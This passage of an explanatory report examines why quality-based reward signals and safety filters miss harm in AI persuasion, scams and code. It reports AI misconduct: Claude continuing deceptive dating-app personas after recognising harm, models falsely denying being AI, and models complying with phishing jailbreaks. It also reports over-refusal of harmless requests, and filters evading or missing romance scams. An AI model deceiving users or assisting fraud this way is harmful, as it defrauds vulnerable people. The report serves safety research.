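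The study also asked 480 people to rate responses while imagining that they had either an honest or a malicious motive. They preferred full answers with either motive. Even when they rated how ethically appropriate a response was, the type of response accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in ratings and the motive for 0.04 per cent. The participants were playing a role, and the researchers had screened the responses for harmful content, so participants may have seen little reason to object. Still, a developer who used such ratings as a proxy for quality would reward full answers to people with bad intentions.

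None of this helps when a fraudster leaves out the motive, because the reward model then cannot distinguish the request from a financial adviser's.

### Would a wiser judge count harm as poor quality?

One could object that this argument relies on too narrow an idea of quality. Nobody would call a lawyer good for drafting a flawless contract that defrauds the client's business partner. A thoughtful rater would consider an answer's consequences, and so would rate a polished scam as a bad answer. On this view, the models that favoured harmful answers had learned from poor judges of quality.

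The Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with this because it fits whatever choices people make, for whatever reason. Lambert's definition of quality as what people would choose also allows for moral reasons. There is some evidence that such judgements carry over to new material. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on conversations the models had not trained on, in which people had labelled each chatbot reply as harmful or not. The harmful replies got significantly lower scores.

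A single score can include harm, as the objection says, but the information about harm still has to come from somewhere. Tanwar and Atanasova changed only the comparisons, keeping the formula and the starting models the same, and the share of dangerous requests on which the refusal scored higher rose from 0.22 to 95.78 per cent. It rose because people had looked for harm. A judge who considers consequences also assesses harm before including it in the rating, so the rating still relies on a harm signal.

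*WildReward* (2026) shows why a reward model that learns from user reactions needs a separate signal for harm. It treats a user who writes "Perfect answer" as satisfied. A thief whose request is refused will not be satisfied, so by that standard the refusal was a bad answer. *WildReward* therefore adds a check in which a language model decides whether a refusal was justified because the request was dangerous.

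A reward model may miss harm because it reacts to the wrong signs. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models, which refused between 0.26 and 40.70 per cent of harmless requests. This rate had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often they complied with harmful requests. The models that refused too much seemed to react to alarming words rather than to intent. This evidence is indirect, because the study tested finished language models and not reward models. But a reward model that reacted the same way would give low scores to honest security work and fail to penalise a politely worded scam.

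Harm in technical material may be visible only to a specialist. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. This is sensible for measuring quality, but it removes many of the comparisons where expert harm would show up. Li and colleagues used three specialists, all doctoral candidates, who judged answers to 173 hazardous questions and spent an average of 1.47 hours on each. At that rate, judging one answer for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward data would take over 48,000 hours.

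Even then, the specialists often disagreed about how harmful an answer was overall. Their agreement was 0.568, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed far more on whether someone could carry out the answer (0.811) and on how much it added to public knowledge (0.768). Li and colleagues explain that the specialists weighed practicality against the seriousness of the outcome differently. Their results suggest that asking raters for one overall rating, as the objection proposes, is a poor way to collect judgements about harm. Some developers keep a separate harm score partly for this reason.

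Even an expert cannot identify a purpose that the user has kept hidden. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They instead asked about more specific things, such as whether the output contained violent or sexual content or denigrated a protected group. A polite email about an unusual payment would pass those checks even if the user meant to use it for fraud.

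A judge could still reason about the average user. If one in 1,000 requests for such an email comes from a thief, the judge might weigh the expected loss of $10 against the benefit to everyone else, and would probably approve the polished version. That may well be the right decision, but it means the thief gets the polished version too.

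## How does training affect harmful persuasion?

Training a model to persuade makes it better at changing minds, and in the largest study so far it also made the model's claims less accurate. Later experiments suggest people rarely notice the inaccurate claims, so a developer can't rely on their ratings to tell an honest argument from a misleading one.

### What good argument and manipulation have in common

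In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them, and adds that people easily conflate the two. The difference depends on whether the claims are true and whether the persuader is hiding something, and the writing may not reveal either.

Helpful advice and harmful persuasion use almost all the same techniques. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used a language model to identify ten strategies in conversations where chatbots argued about the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants. The strategies include asking about the user's situation, replying to what the user just said, acknowledging concerns, citing sources and appealing to fairness. Good doctors do all of these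 things, as do fraudsters who spend weeks winning a victim's trust.

People may even rate the misleading argument more highly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It shifted average belief substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it did, and they reported more trust in AI. A reward model fitted to such ratings could easily learn to score the false argument higher.

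The truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more very large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for one. But a developer who collects only ratings would miss these advantages, because they appeared in people's beliefs.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also found that people were poor at noticing errors. They checked the claims that human and AI persuaders made, and asked the persuaders' conversation partners for their impressions. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

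### What happened when researchers trained models to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion training. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and the average final rating of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

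The researchers tried two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the other method, they fitted a reward model to 56,283 conversations, so that it predicted how far a reply would move the person's opinion. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, and the system sent the one with the highest score:

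reply sent = the *y*ᵢ with the largest *r*(*h*, *y*ᵢ),

where *h* is the conversation so far. Choosing replies this way leaves the language model itself unchanged, but it favours the same replies that training on the score would favour.

The reward model learned from how much participants' opinions moved, so participants never had to say which reply was better. Its score therefore does not measure whether a claim is true or whether the position deserves support.

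The reward model added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open models from Meta, an increase of about a third over the 7.3 points reported in the version of the study published in *Science*. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Closed models such as GPT-4.5 gained only 0.63 points on average, from a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that companies' own post-training makes replies more uniform, so a reward model has less variety to choose from.

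They then used a language model with web search to check the claims, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the share varied with how the researchers or the developer had trained or instructed the model that made them. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| What changed | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
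|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to the open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Larger open model told to make up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly. The difference in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o was much larger, and it came from OpenAI's own post-training, whose details the researchers could not see. OpenAI was presumably trying to make a better general assistant. If so, ordinary post-training increased persuasion and reduced accuracy more than deliberate persuasion training did.

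False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The total mattered more, and across the eight persuasion strategies they tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong.

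The increase in claims explains only part of the reward model's effect. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. It must also have favoured other features of the replies, which the study does not identify.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. That is roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. It would also make about three times as many true claims, so a reader who judged the argument by how well informed it seemed would probably prefer it.

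### Which stage of training makes the difference?

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) compared training stages directly in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* and reached a different conclusion about which method works. They started with a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model that someone had already altered to refuse less. It still declined to make text more persuasive, so they first trained it on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, and it then complied.

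They then fine-tuned the model on pairs of claims and arguments from Anthropic's published persuasion dataset. Finally, they applied preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They paired arguments for the same claim and treated the one that had changed readers' minds more as the better answer.

The researchers assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Four groups read texts by one of the models, tailored to their personal profiles, on ten political questions. The fifth group read a single neutral sentence on each question. Everyone stated their position before and after reading.

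| Texts | People | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, then preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the change in attitude by 73 per cent. The two averages differed by 0.30 standard deviations (effect size *d* = 0.30), a fairly small effect. Preference optimisation then added almost nothing (*d* = 0.03), and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral sentences (*d* = −0.01).

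So imitation worked here and learning from comparisons did not, the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Dalmiere and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so the last stage gave the model little new to learn from. With about 175 people in each group, the estimated effect of that stage also has a margin of error of about ±0.21, so a real gain of 0.2 would fit the data. Dalmiere and colleagues caution that their result does not show that the two models are equally persuasive.

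The result for GPT-4 is harder to explain. In the larger study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and the effect of training depended on people's initial attitudes, which violated an assumption of their main analysis. I conclude from the study that fine-tuning can make a small, compliant model more persuasive, but I put little weight on its ranking of methods.

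To choose the best settings for each stage, the researchers had another language model label sample outputs as coherent or gibberish, with instructions to ignore truth and safety. The sample requests included deliberately false and hateful statements, so a fluent argument for a falsehood would count as coherent. That was reasonable for an experiment on persuasion, but the labels measured only coherence, as a proxy for quality, so choosing settings this way could not make the model less harmful.

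### How persuasive are current models?

In 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with that of ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. After coaching against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

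Speed and length explain most of the gap in persuasion between the AI and the debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

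AI also persuaded people to give more money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The experiment gives no reason to think that this skill works only for good causes.

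Chen and colleagues found that newer models were also more persuasive than campaign advertising. Conversations with four models increased support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video lasting under a minute. The conversations required more attention, which may account for some of the difference.

Their results also weaken the idea that persuasion depends mainly on facts. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study, which was to argue with facts and evidence, and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with it, compared with 20.4 with a plain instruction to persuade. Urging people to take a concrete action was the strategy most strongly associated with changes in attitude, but the researchers did not assign strategies at random, so the association may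 not be causal.

All of these experiments exposed paid participants to a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

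The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world. Covert campaigns are hard to observe, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that they fail, but the field experiment supports the general point.

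These limits apply mainly to mass political influence. The result of the open conversation is more relevant to fraudsters and extremist recruiters, who need only a few people willing to keep talking.

### Ability and willingness

A model that can persuade may still refuse to. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether models are willing to try. One model plays the persuader, another plays the user, and a third judges whether each of the persuader's messages contains an attempt at persuasion. The test does not measure whether the attempt would work, so the researchers can include topics that they could not ethically try out on people.

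The test covers 600 topics in six groups, from plain facts to serious crimes. Every model argued for the harmless topics, and many argued for harmful ones too. GPT-4o refused only 10 to 40 per cent of the openly harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30 per cent of the most ethically fraught cases. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused.

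Newer models comply less often with some of these requests. After Kowal and colleagues told Google about their findings, a later version of Gemini 2.5 showed a drop of more than 50 percentage points in willingness to argue for extreme topics. Costello and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

Models hardly ever refuse to argue about ordinary politics. In the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, which included GPT-5, a model declined to argue its assigned side in one conversation. So developers have made models less willing to argue for particular topics, with no sign that this made them worse at arguing. Letting models argue about ordinary politics is sensible, since many people have honest uses for a persuasive case about the minimum wage, but it means refusals protect only against harm visible in the text.

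### Can a classifier recognise manipulative text?

A developer might try to get a harm signal from the text itself by training a classifier to detect manipulation. The available evidence concerns the easier task of detecting persuasion of any kind. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) introduces Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 texts in six languages. Four language models rewrote persuasive news passages, diplomats' posts and Reddit arguments by paraphrasing them, intensifying the persuasion or making it subtler. The models also wrote new persuasive texts from one-sentence summaries.

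The researchers then used four language models to classify texts as persuasive or unpersuasive. They scored the models with F1, which falls when a detector misses persuasive texts or flags unpersuasive ones. The table compares scores on English AI text with scores on the human originals.

| How the AI produced the text | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Wrote freely from a summary | +9.75% |
| Intensified the persuasion | +5.33% |
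| Paraphrased | −0.67% |
| Made the persuasion subtler | −20.42% |

By default, models write persuasion that is easier to spot than human persuasion, probably because they overdo it. A single instruction to be subtle makes it harder to spot than human persuasion. Modzelewski and colleagues did not measure whether the subtle versions still changed anyone's mind, so some may have been harder to detect because they contained less persuasion.

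Using such a detector in training would penalise a candid argument on Reddit as readily as propaganda, because both are persuasive. A model could also learn to avoid the penalty by persuading more subtly, which would lower its measured persuasion without necessarily making it more honest.

### Could accuracy serve as a harm signal?

Accuracy is a more promising candidate, because manipulation often relies on falsehoods and a program can check many of them. When Costello and colleagues instructed models to give only accurate information, the models became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The 2025 study suggests that requiring accuracy would make honest persuaders only slightly less persuasive, if at all, since fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by almost 5 points without making the models less persuasive.

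An instruction protects nobody from a user who leaves it out, so developers would have to build accuracy into training. The simplest way would be to subtract a penalty from the persuasion score for each false claim:

score = predicted change in opinion − *λ* × number of false claims,

where *λ* sets how many points of persuasion one falsehood costs. None of these studies trained a model on such a score, so how well it would work is unknown.

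The penalty should be based on the number of false claims, because a reward based on their share of the total would encourage padding with true but trivial claims. Suppose an argument makes 10 claims, 3 of them false, so it is 70 per cent accurate. Adding 20 true but trivial claims raises its accuracy to 90 per cent without removing any of the false ones. If each added claim also makes the argument 0.30 points more persuasive, as the average in the 2025 study suggests, the padded version would be 6 points more persuasive.

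Even an accuracy penalty that caught every false claim would miss much harmful persuasion, because much of it urges people to do something, and "you should join us" is neither true nor false. The penalty would also fall on honest campaigners who get a figure wrong, so it measures error better than harm.

True statements can mislead as well. Suppose a million people receive a vaccine and 20 develop a certain illness within a month, the same number who would have developed it without the vaccine. A text that accurately describes all 20 cases and says nothing else would lead many readers to think the vaccine is dangerous. It contains no false claims, so its penalty is zero. The propagandist's faithful news summaries from the first section would also receive no penalty.

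A checker could catch the vaccine text only by comparing it with the facts it leaves out and deciding which omissions matter. This is feasible when a number is obviously missing, such as how many people fall ill without the vaccine. But on a contested question such as the minimum wage, every short argument leaves out something the other side considers essential, so a developer who penalised these omissions would often be taking sides.

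## Why do AI-written scams pass safety filters?

AI-written scams pass safety filters mainly because the filters are designed to detect other kinds of harm or check each message separately. Training for quality contributes before the filtering stage, by making the messages convincing and removing the mistakes that people use to recognise a scam. In one study, three widely used filters detected none of 250 romance scams, although one of them caught nearly all the tax scams.

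### How scammers use language models

In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims of these scams. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them victims of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, managers and money launderers.

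The fraud has three stages. A worker first makes contact, often with a message that seems meant for someone else, then builds trust over weeks or months. Finally, senior staff take over to extract the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on the first two stages, which consist of routine, scripted conversation. The share may differ elsewhere, but 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers.

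All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the conversation so far. Nobody described a model running the whole scam, and insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of the scammers' requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. A filter has little to detect in such requests, because a scammer translating "remember to eat lunch" into Spanish makes the same request as anyone else.

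### Can a model win someone's trust?

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust on its own. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other was a person from the university with six hours of training. Both partners followed an approach from scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship to friendship.

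On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, a stand-in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent. Participants also reported more trust in the AI overall (*p* = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. Participants also rated the AI as seeming more reliable, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.076).

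With only 22 participants, the result for the app is weaker than it looks from the percentages. About 10 people installed the AI's app and 4 installed the human's. In an exact test for paired answers, that difference would be significant at the 5 per cent level only if all 4 people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle game, so some participants may just have preferred one of them.

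Real fraud also differs from the experiment. The human partners lacked a scammer's months of practice, and the participants had agreed to talk every day, whereas many real targets never reply. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The study is reasonable evidence that a model can win trust at least as well as a lightly trained person, but it can't show how many people would lose money.

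Participants' comments suggest why the AI did well. One called it "a very good listener", and most participants sent it well over half of their messages. Preference training rewards good listening, as in Lambert's example of a sympathetic reply to a user panicking about a presentation. Gressel and colleagues likewise argue that scammers exploit the empathy and helpfulness that attract other users to these models.

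### What three safety filters detected

To test the filters, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days. They didn't use real victims' messages because they considered it unethical to send them to outside companies. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40 per cent of the conversations for realism. The researchers also generated tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats for comparison.

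The filters tested were Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Each filter checked one message at a time, and a conversation counted as flagged if any message in it triggered the filter.

| Type of conversation | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by Moderation API | Flagged by Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
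| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When the researchers read the flagged romance-baiting conversations, they found that every flag was a mistake. For example, the Moderation API had classified some affectionate teasing about a person's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate at 0.0 per cent for all three filters.

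Filters can miss scams when they lack a category that covers them. Two of the filters missed all the tax scams, even though the scams used urgent threats to demand money. Those two filters mainly screen for toxicity and similar harms and do not target fraud. Llama Guard 3, which has a category for non-violent crime, caught almost every tax scam.

That category did not help with romance-baiting. Gressel and colleagues explain that supportive conversation is "benign in isolation", and they ended each conversation before anyone extracted money, so the test was hard for a filter. A filter that flagged friendly messages at this stage would also flag many real friendships.

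Making the filters more sensitive would not solve this. If a filter wrongly flags a friendly message with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The romance-baiting conversations had 30 to 50 turns a day, or about 280 in a week. At that length, a filter that wrongly flagged only 1 message in 1,350 would flag 18.8 per cent of conversations, the same share as the Moderation API. A filter sensitive enough to wrongly flag 1 friendly message in 100 would flag 94 per cent of honest conversations of the same length.

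The result is limited to AI-written conversations, and a newer filter than Llama Guard 3, which dates from 2024, might do better. For the filters tested, finding no correct detections in 250 such conversations implies a true detection rate below about 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

### Scams that ask for a click and scams that ask for a reply

Real messages show a similar contrast. For *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), Lu and Butler collected 175,430 scam exchanges posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. About half asked the recipient to click a link, for example to pay a road toll or rearrange a delivery. The rest, including romance scams, fake job offers and "wrong number" scams, asked for a reply. In a "wrong number" scam, a message apparently sent by mistake leads to a friendship and then a request for money.

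Four language models judged whether each exchange looked like a scam. Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9 per cent of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5 per cent of the harmless conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8 per cent of the scams. A model its developer had fine-tuned to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2 per cent of the harmless conversations, which would make it useless in practice.

All four models misclassified wrong-number scams more than any other kind, while delivery and toll scams were among the easiest to classify. Lu and Butler attribute this to templates. Messages in the largest group of delivery scams were almost identical, but a wrong-number scam changes with each reply from the victim. Reports of scams that ask for a reply, as wrong-number scams do, roughly doubled each year, while reports of scams that ask for a click grew by 57 per cent a year.

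The test is weak evidence that models can tell templated scams from genuine notices, such as the polished scam and the real bank notice in the first section. The harmless conversations came from a collection of chats about general topics, so they presumably included few, if any, genuine notices from delivery companies or toll authorities. A model that called every such notice a scam would have done very well.

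*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 2,742 messages and posts, sorted into scams, clean messages and uncertain cases. With a simple instruction, the best model identified 92 per cent of the scams but only 58 per cent of the clean messages. One of the smaller models recognised just 2 per cent of the clean messages because it called nearly everything a scam.

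Even expert annotators could not classify the messages in the uncertain group without further information, such as the sender's address or what lay behind a link. Such messages made up 29 per cent of the collection and 33 per cent of a much larger one belonging to a security company. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may find clues that the annotators missed. But for a good share of suspicious messages, the text alone probably isn't enough to classify them.

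Narayanan and Kapoor would look outside the text for evidence of a scam, for example in lists of dangerous web addresses. Lu and Butler's results suggest that these lists have large gaps. They looked up 31,288 links from their scam messages on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 security products. VirusTotal had no analysis of 71 per cent of the links, and a list can't block a page that nobody has checked. No product had flagged 64 per cent of the rest. These figures overstate the failure, because some of the links led to ordinary sites or may since have become harmless.

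### Phishing aimed at older people

A phishing email is usually a single message, so a filter can check the whole text at once. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) examined whether models would write such emails and whether older people would fall for them.

Researchers sent 40 requests to each of six models. Some requests asked openly for phishing, some left out the criminal purpose, and others tried to bypass the model's refusals. Another language model then judged whether each answer contained phishing content. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick each complied with at least 70 per cent of the requests in one or more of these groups.

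These differences suggest that developers can do much to stop models from complying with requests that reveal their purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were among the more capable models in the test, so their caution is very unlikely to have come from poor writing ability. But one model's refusal gives limited protection while others comply, because a fraudster can switch models.

A filter that checks only the finished email can miss a scam that would be easy to catch from the request. In one example from the study, the researchers' request said outright that the aim was to scam people for money, but the resulting email was a short, casual invitation to free coffee at a charity event. The email contained almost nothing that a filter could have flagged. Heiding and Lermen say that it is generally impossible to tell the intention behind a message from its content alone.

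In the human trial, 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California each received one to three AI-written emails. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. With a group of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 18 per cent. Of the 268 emails sent, 12 succeeded, or 4.5 per cent.

The trade publication Carrier Management (2025), which carried a Reuters report on the trial, adds that five of the nine emails drew clicks and that the results do not rank the chatbots' ability to deceive. The trial had no emails by human scammers for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing works on some people, but not that it works better than phishing written by humans. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual. A click is also only the first step towards losing money.

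### A network of dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger operation whose product was conversation. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and used Claude to write as invented people. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person.

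Users got a limited number of messages and paid for more. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. Anthropic reports that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". An honest companion app could send the same messages to customers who knew they were talking to an AI. The fraud was in the advertising, which Claude could not check from the conversation.

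In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, however, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and still replied in character. Better detection would not have helped in those exchanges, some of which involved users who disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Developers could also train models to admit that they are AIs. Gressel and colleagues gave their scam persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each one, in several ways, whether it was an AI. None of them admitted it in any of 300 attempts. A false denial is visible in the text, so developers could penalise it without working out whether a fraud is under way. The rule would sometimes spoil the fiction for people who knowingly use a companion app, but that seems a minor drawback.

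Companies may also learn of such operations from outside sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used dating personas to build trust before offering fake investments. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Companies can also detect a scam from patterns across a whole account, even when no single conversation reveals it.

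### Do models stop more scams than they help?

People also use language models to protect themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it to carry them out. The company saw people check for scams millions of times a month. For every operation in its report, the company found cases where ChatGPT had correctly identified the scam for a potential victim.

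This is a real benefit, and people would lose it if the model refused to discuss fraud. But the estimate compares numbers of uses, which is a poor guide to the balance of harm. Someone who checks a text message protects one person, usually themselves, while a scammer can send one translated script to hundreds of people.

OpenAI can also count only the scam use it recognises. Suppose it sees 3 million checks and 1 million uses by scammers, a ratio of three to one. If it missed another million scammer uses because they looked like ordinary translation, the true ratio would be 1.5 to one. Such requests are the hardest to recognise, so the published ratio is probably too high.

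OpenAI considers the method of distribution important to a scam's success, however much AI the scam uses. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, and suggests that the agency's social media advertisements were a key reason people responded. That is a good reason to act against advertisements and accounts as well as text. The text still matters, because the scammers used manipulative messages written with ChatGPT to press their targets into a series of growing payments.

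### Which failures have which cause?

None of the safety filters in these studies scored text for quality, so their failures are not direct evidence about quality proxies. Judging quality instead causes problems when a person or a detector treats bad writing as a warning sign, because scammers routinely use ChatGPT to fix their grammar and spelling. One of the instructions that Topcuoglu and colleagues gave their models listed poor grammar or spelling among 12 common signs of a scam. Quality training also helps explain why participants in the seven-day trial found the AI good company.

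Filters missed the tax and e-commerce scams because their harm categories were too narrow. The three filters checked the same conversations, and the one with a category for crime caught most of the scams. A category meant for other harms can even interfere with detecting scams. When Lu and Butler asked GPT-5 to judge their scam messages, the service refused to assess 6,149 of them because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. Narrow categories are the easiest of the failures to fix, because developers can add fraud to the harms a filter looks for.

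Llama Guard 3 caught tax scams but missed romance-baiting, most likely because it judged one message at a time. Nobody has confirmed this by running the same filter over complete conversations, though the test would be simple with the ones Gressel and colleagues have published. Lu and Butler's results give some reason to doubt the explanation, because their models read each posted exchange as a whole and still did worst on wrong-number scams. But many of those posts probably showed only the first few messages, before the fraud had developed.

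Even a filter that checked every conversation in full would have missed the fraud in the dating apps, because detecting it required knowing what the studio had told its customers.

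## What separates harmful code from good code?

Often the only difference between harmful code and good code is whether the owner of the target computer has agreed to its use, and the code doesn't show that. This makes cyber offence the hardest case for a quality signal. Propaganda may contain a false claim that someone can check, but an attack tool and a security-testing tool can be the same program. Developers have trained models to be much better at refusing openly malicious requests, but attackers get round some of these refusals by asking for ordinary components.

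### What a test can measure

Developers often train a model to write code by running what it writes. They set a task *x* and a number of automatic tests, and reward the program *y* for the share it passes:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = tests passed / tests set.

If a model is trained only to write code that looks good, the attack programs it writes might not run. Training on tests removes most of that accidental protection, because code that doesn't run usually fails the tests.

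Permission does not appear in the formula, and more tests, or harder ones, would not change this.

Good and harmful code overlap most in work on security flaws. Before repairing a flaw, a defender has to find it and show that it is real, since many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. The most convincing demonstration is a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. An attacker needs the same skills up to this point, so a training task that rewards confirmed flaws also teaches much of an attacker's work.

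Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a criminal who apparently profited from both reporting security flaws and extorting companies. The attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies, and had also broken into both and extorted them.

### Asking for ordinary components

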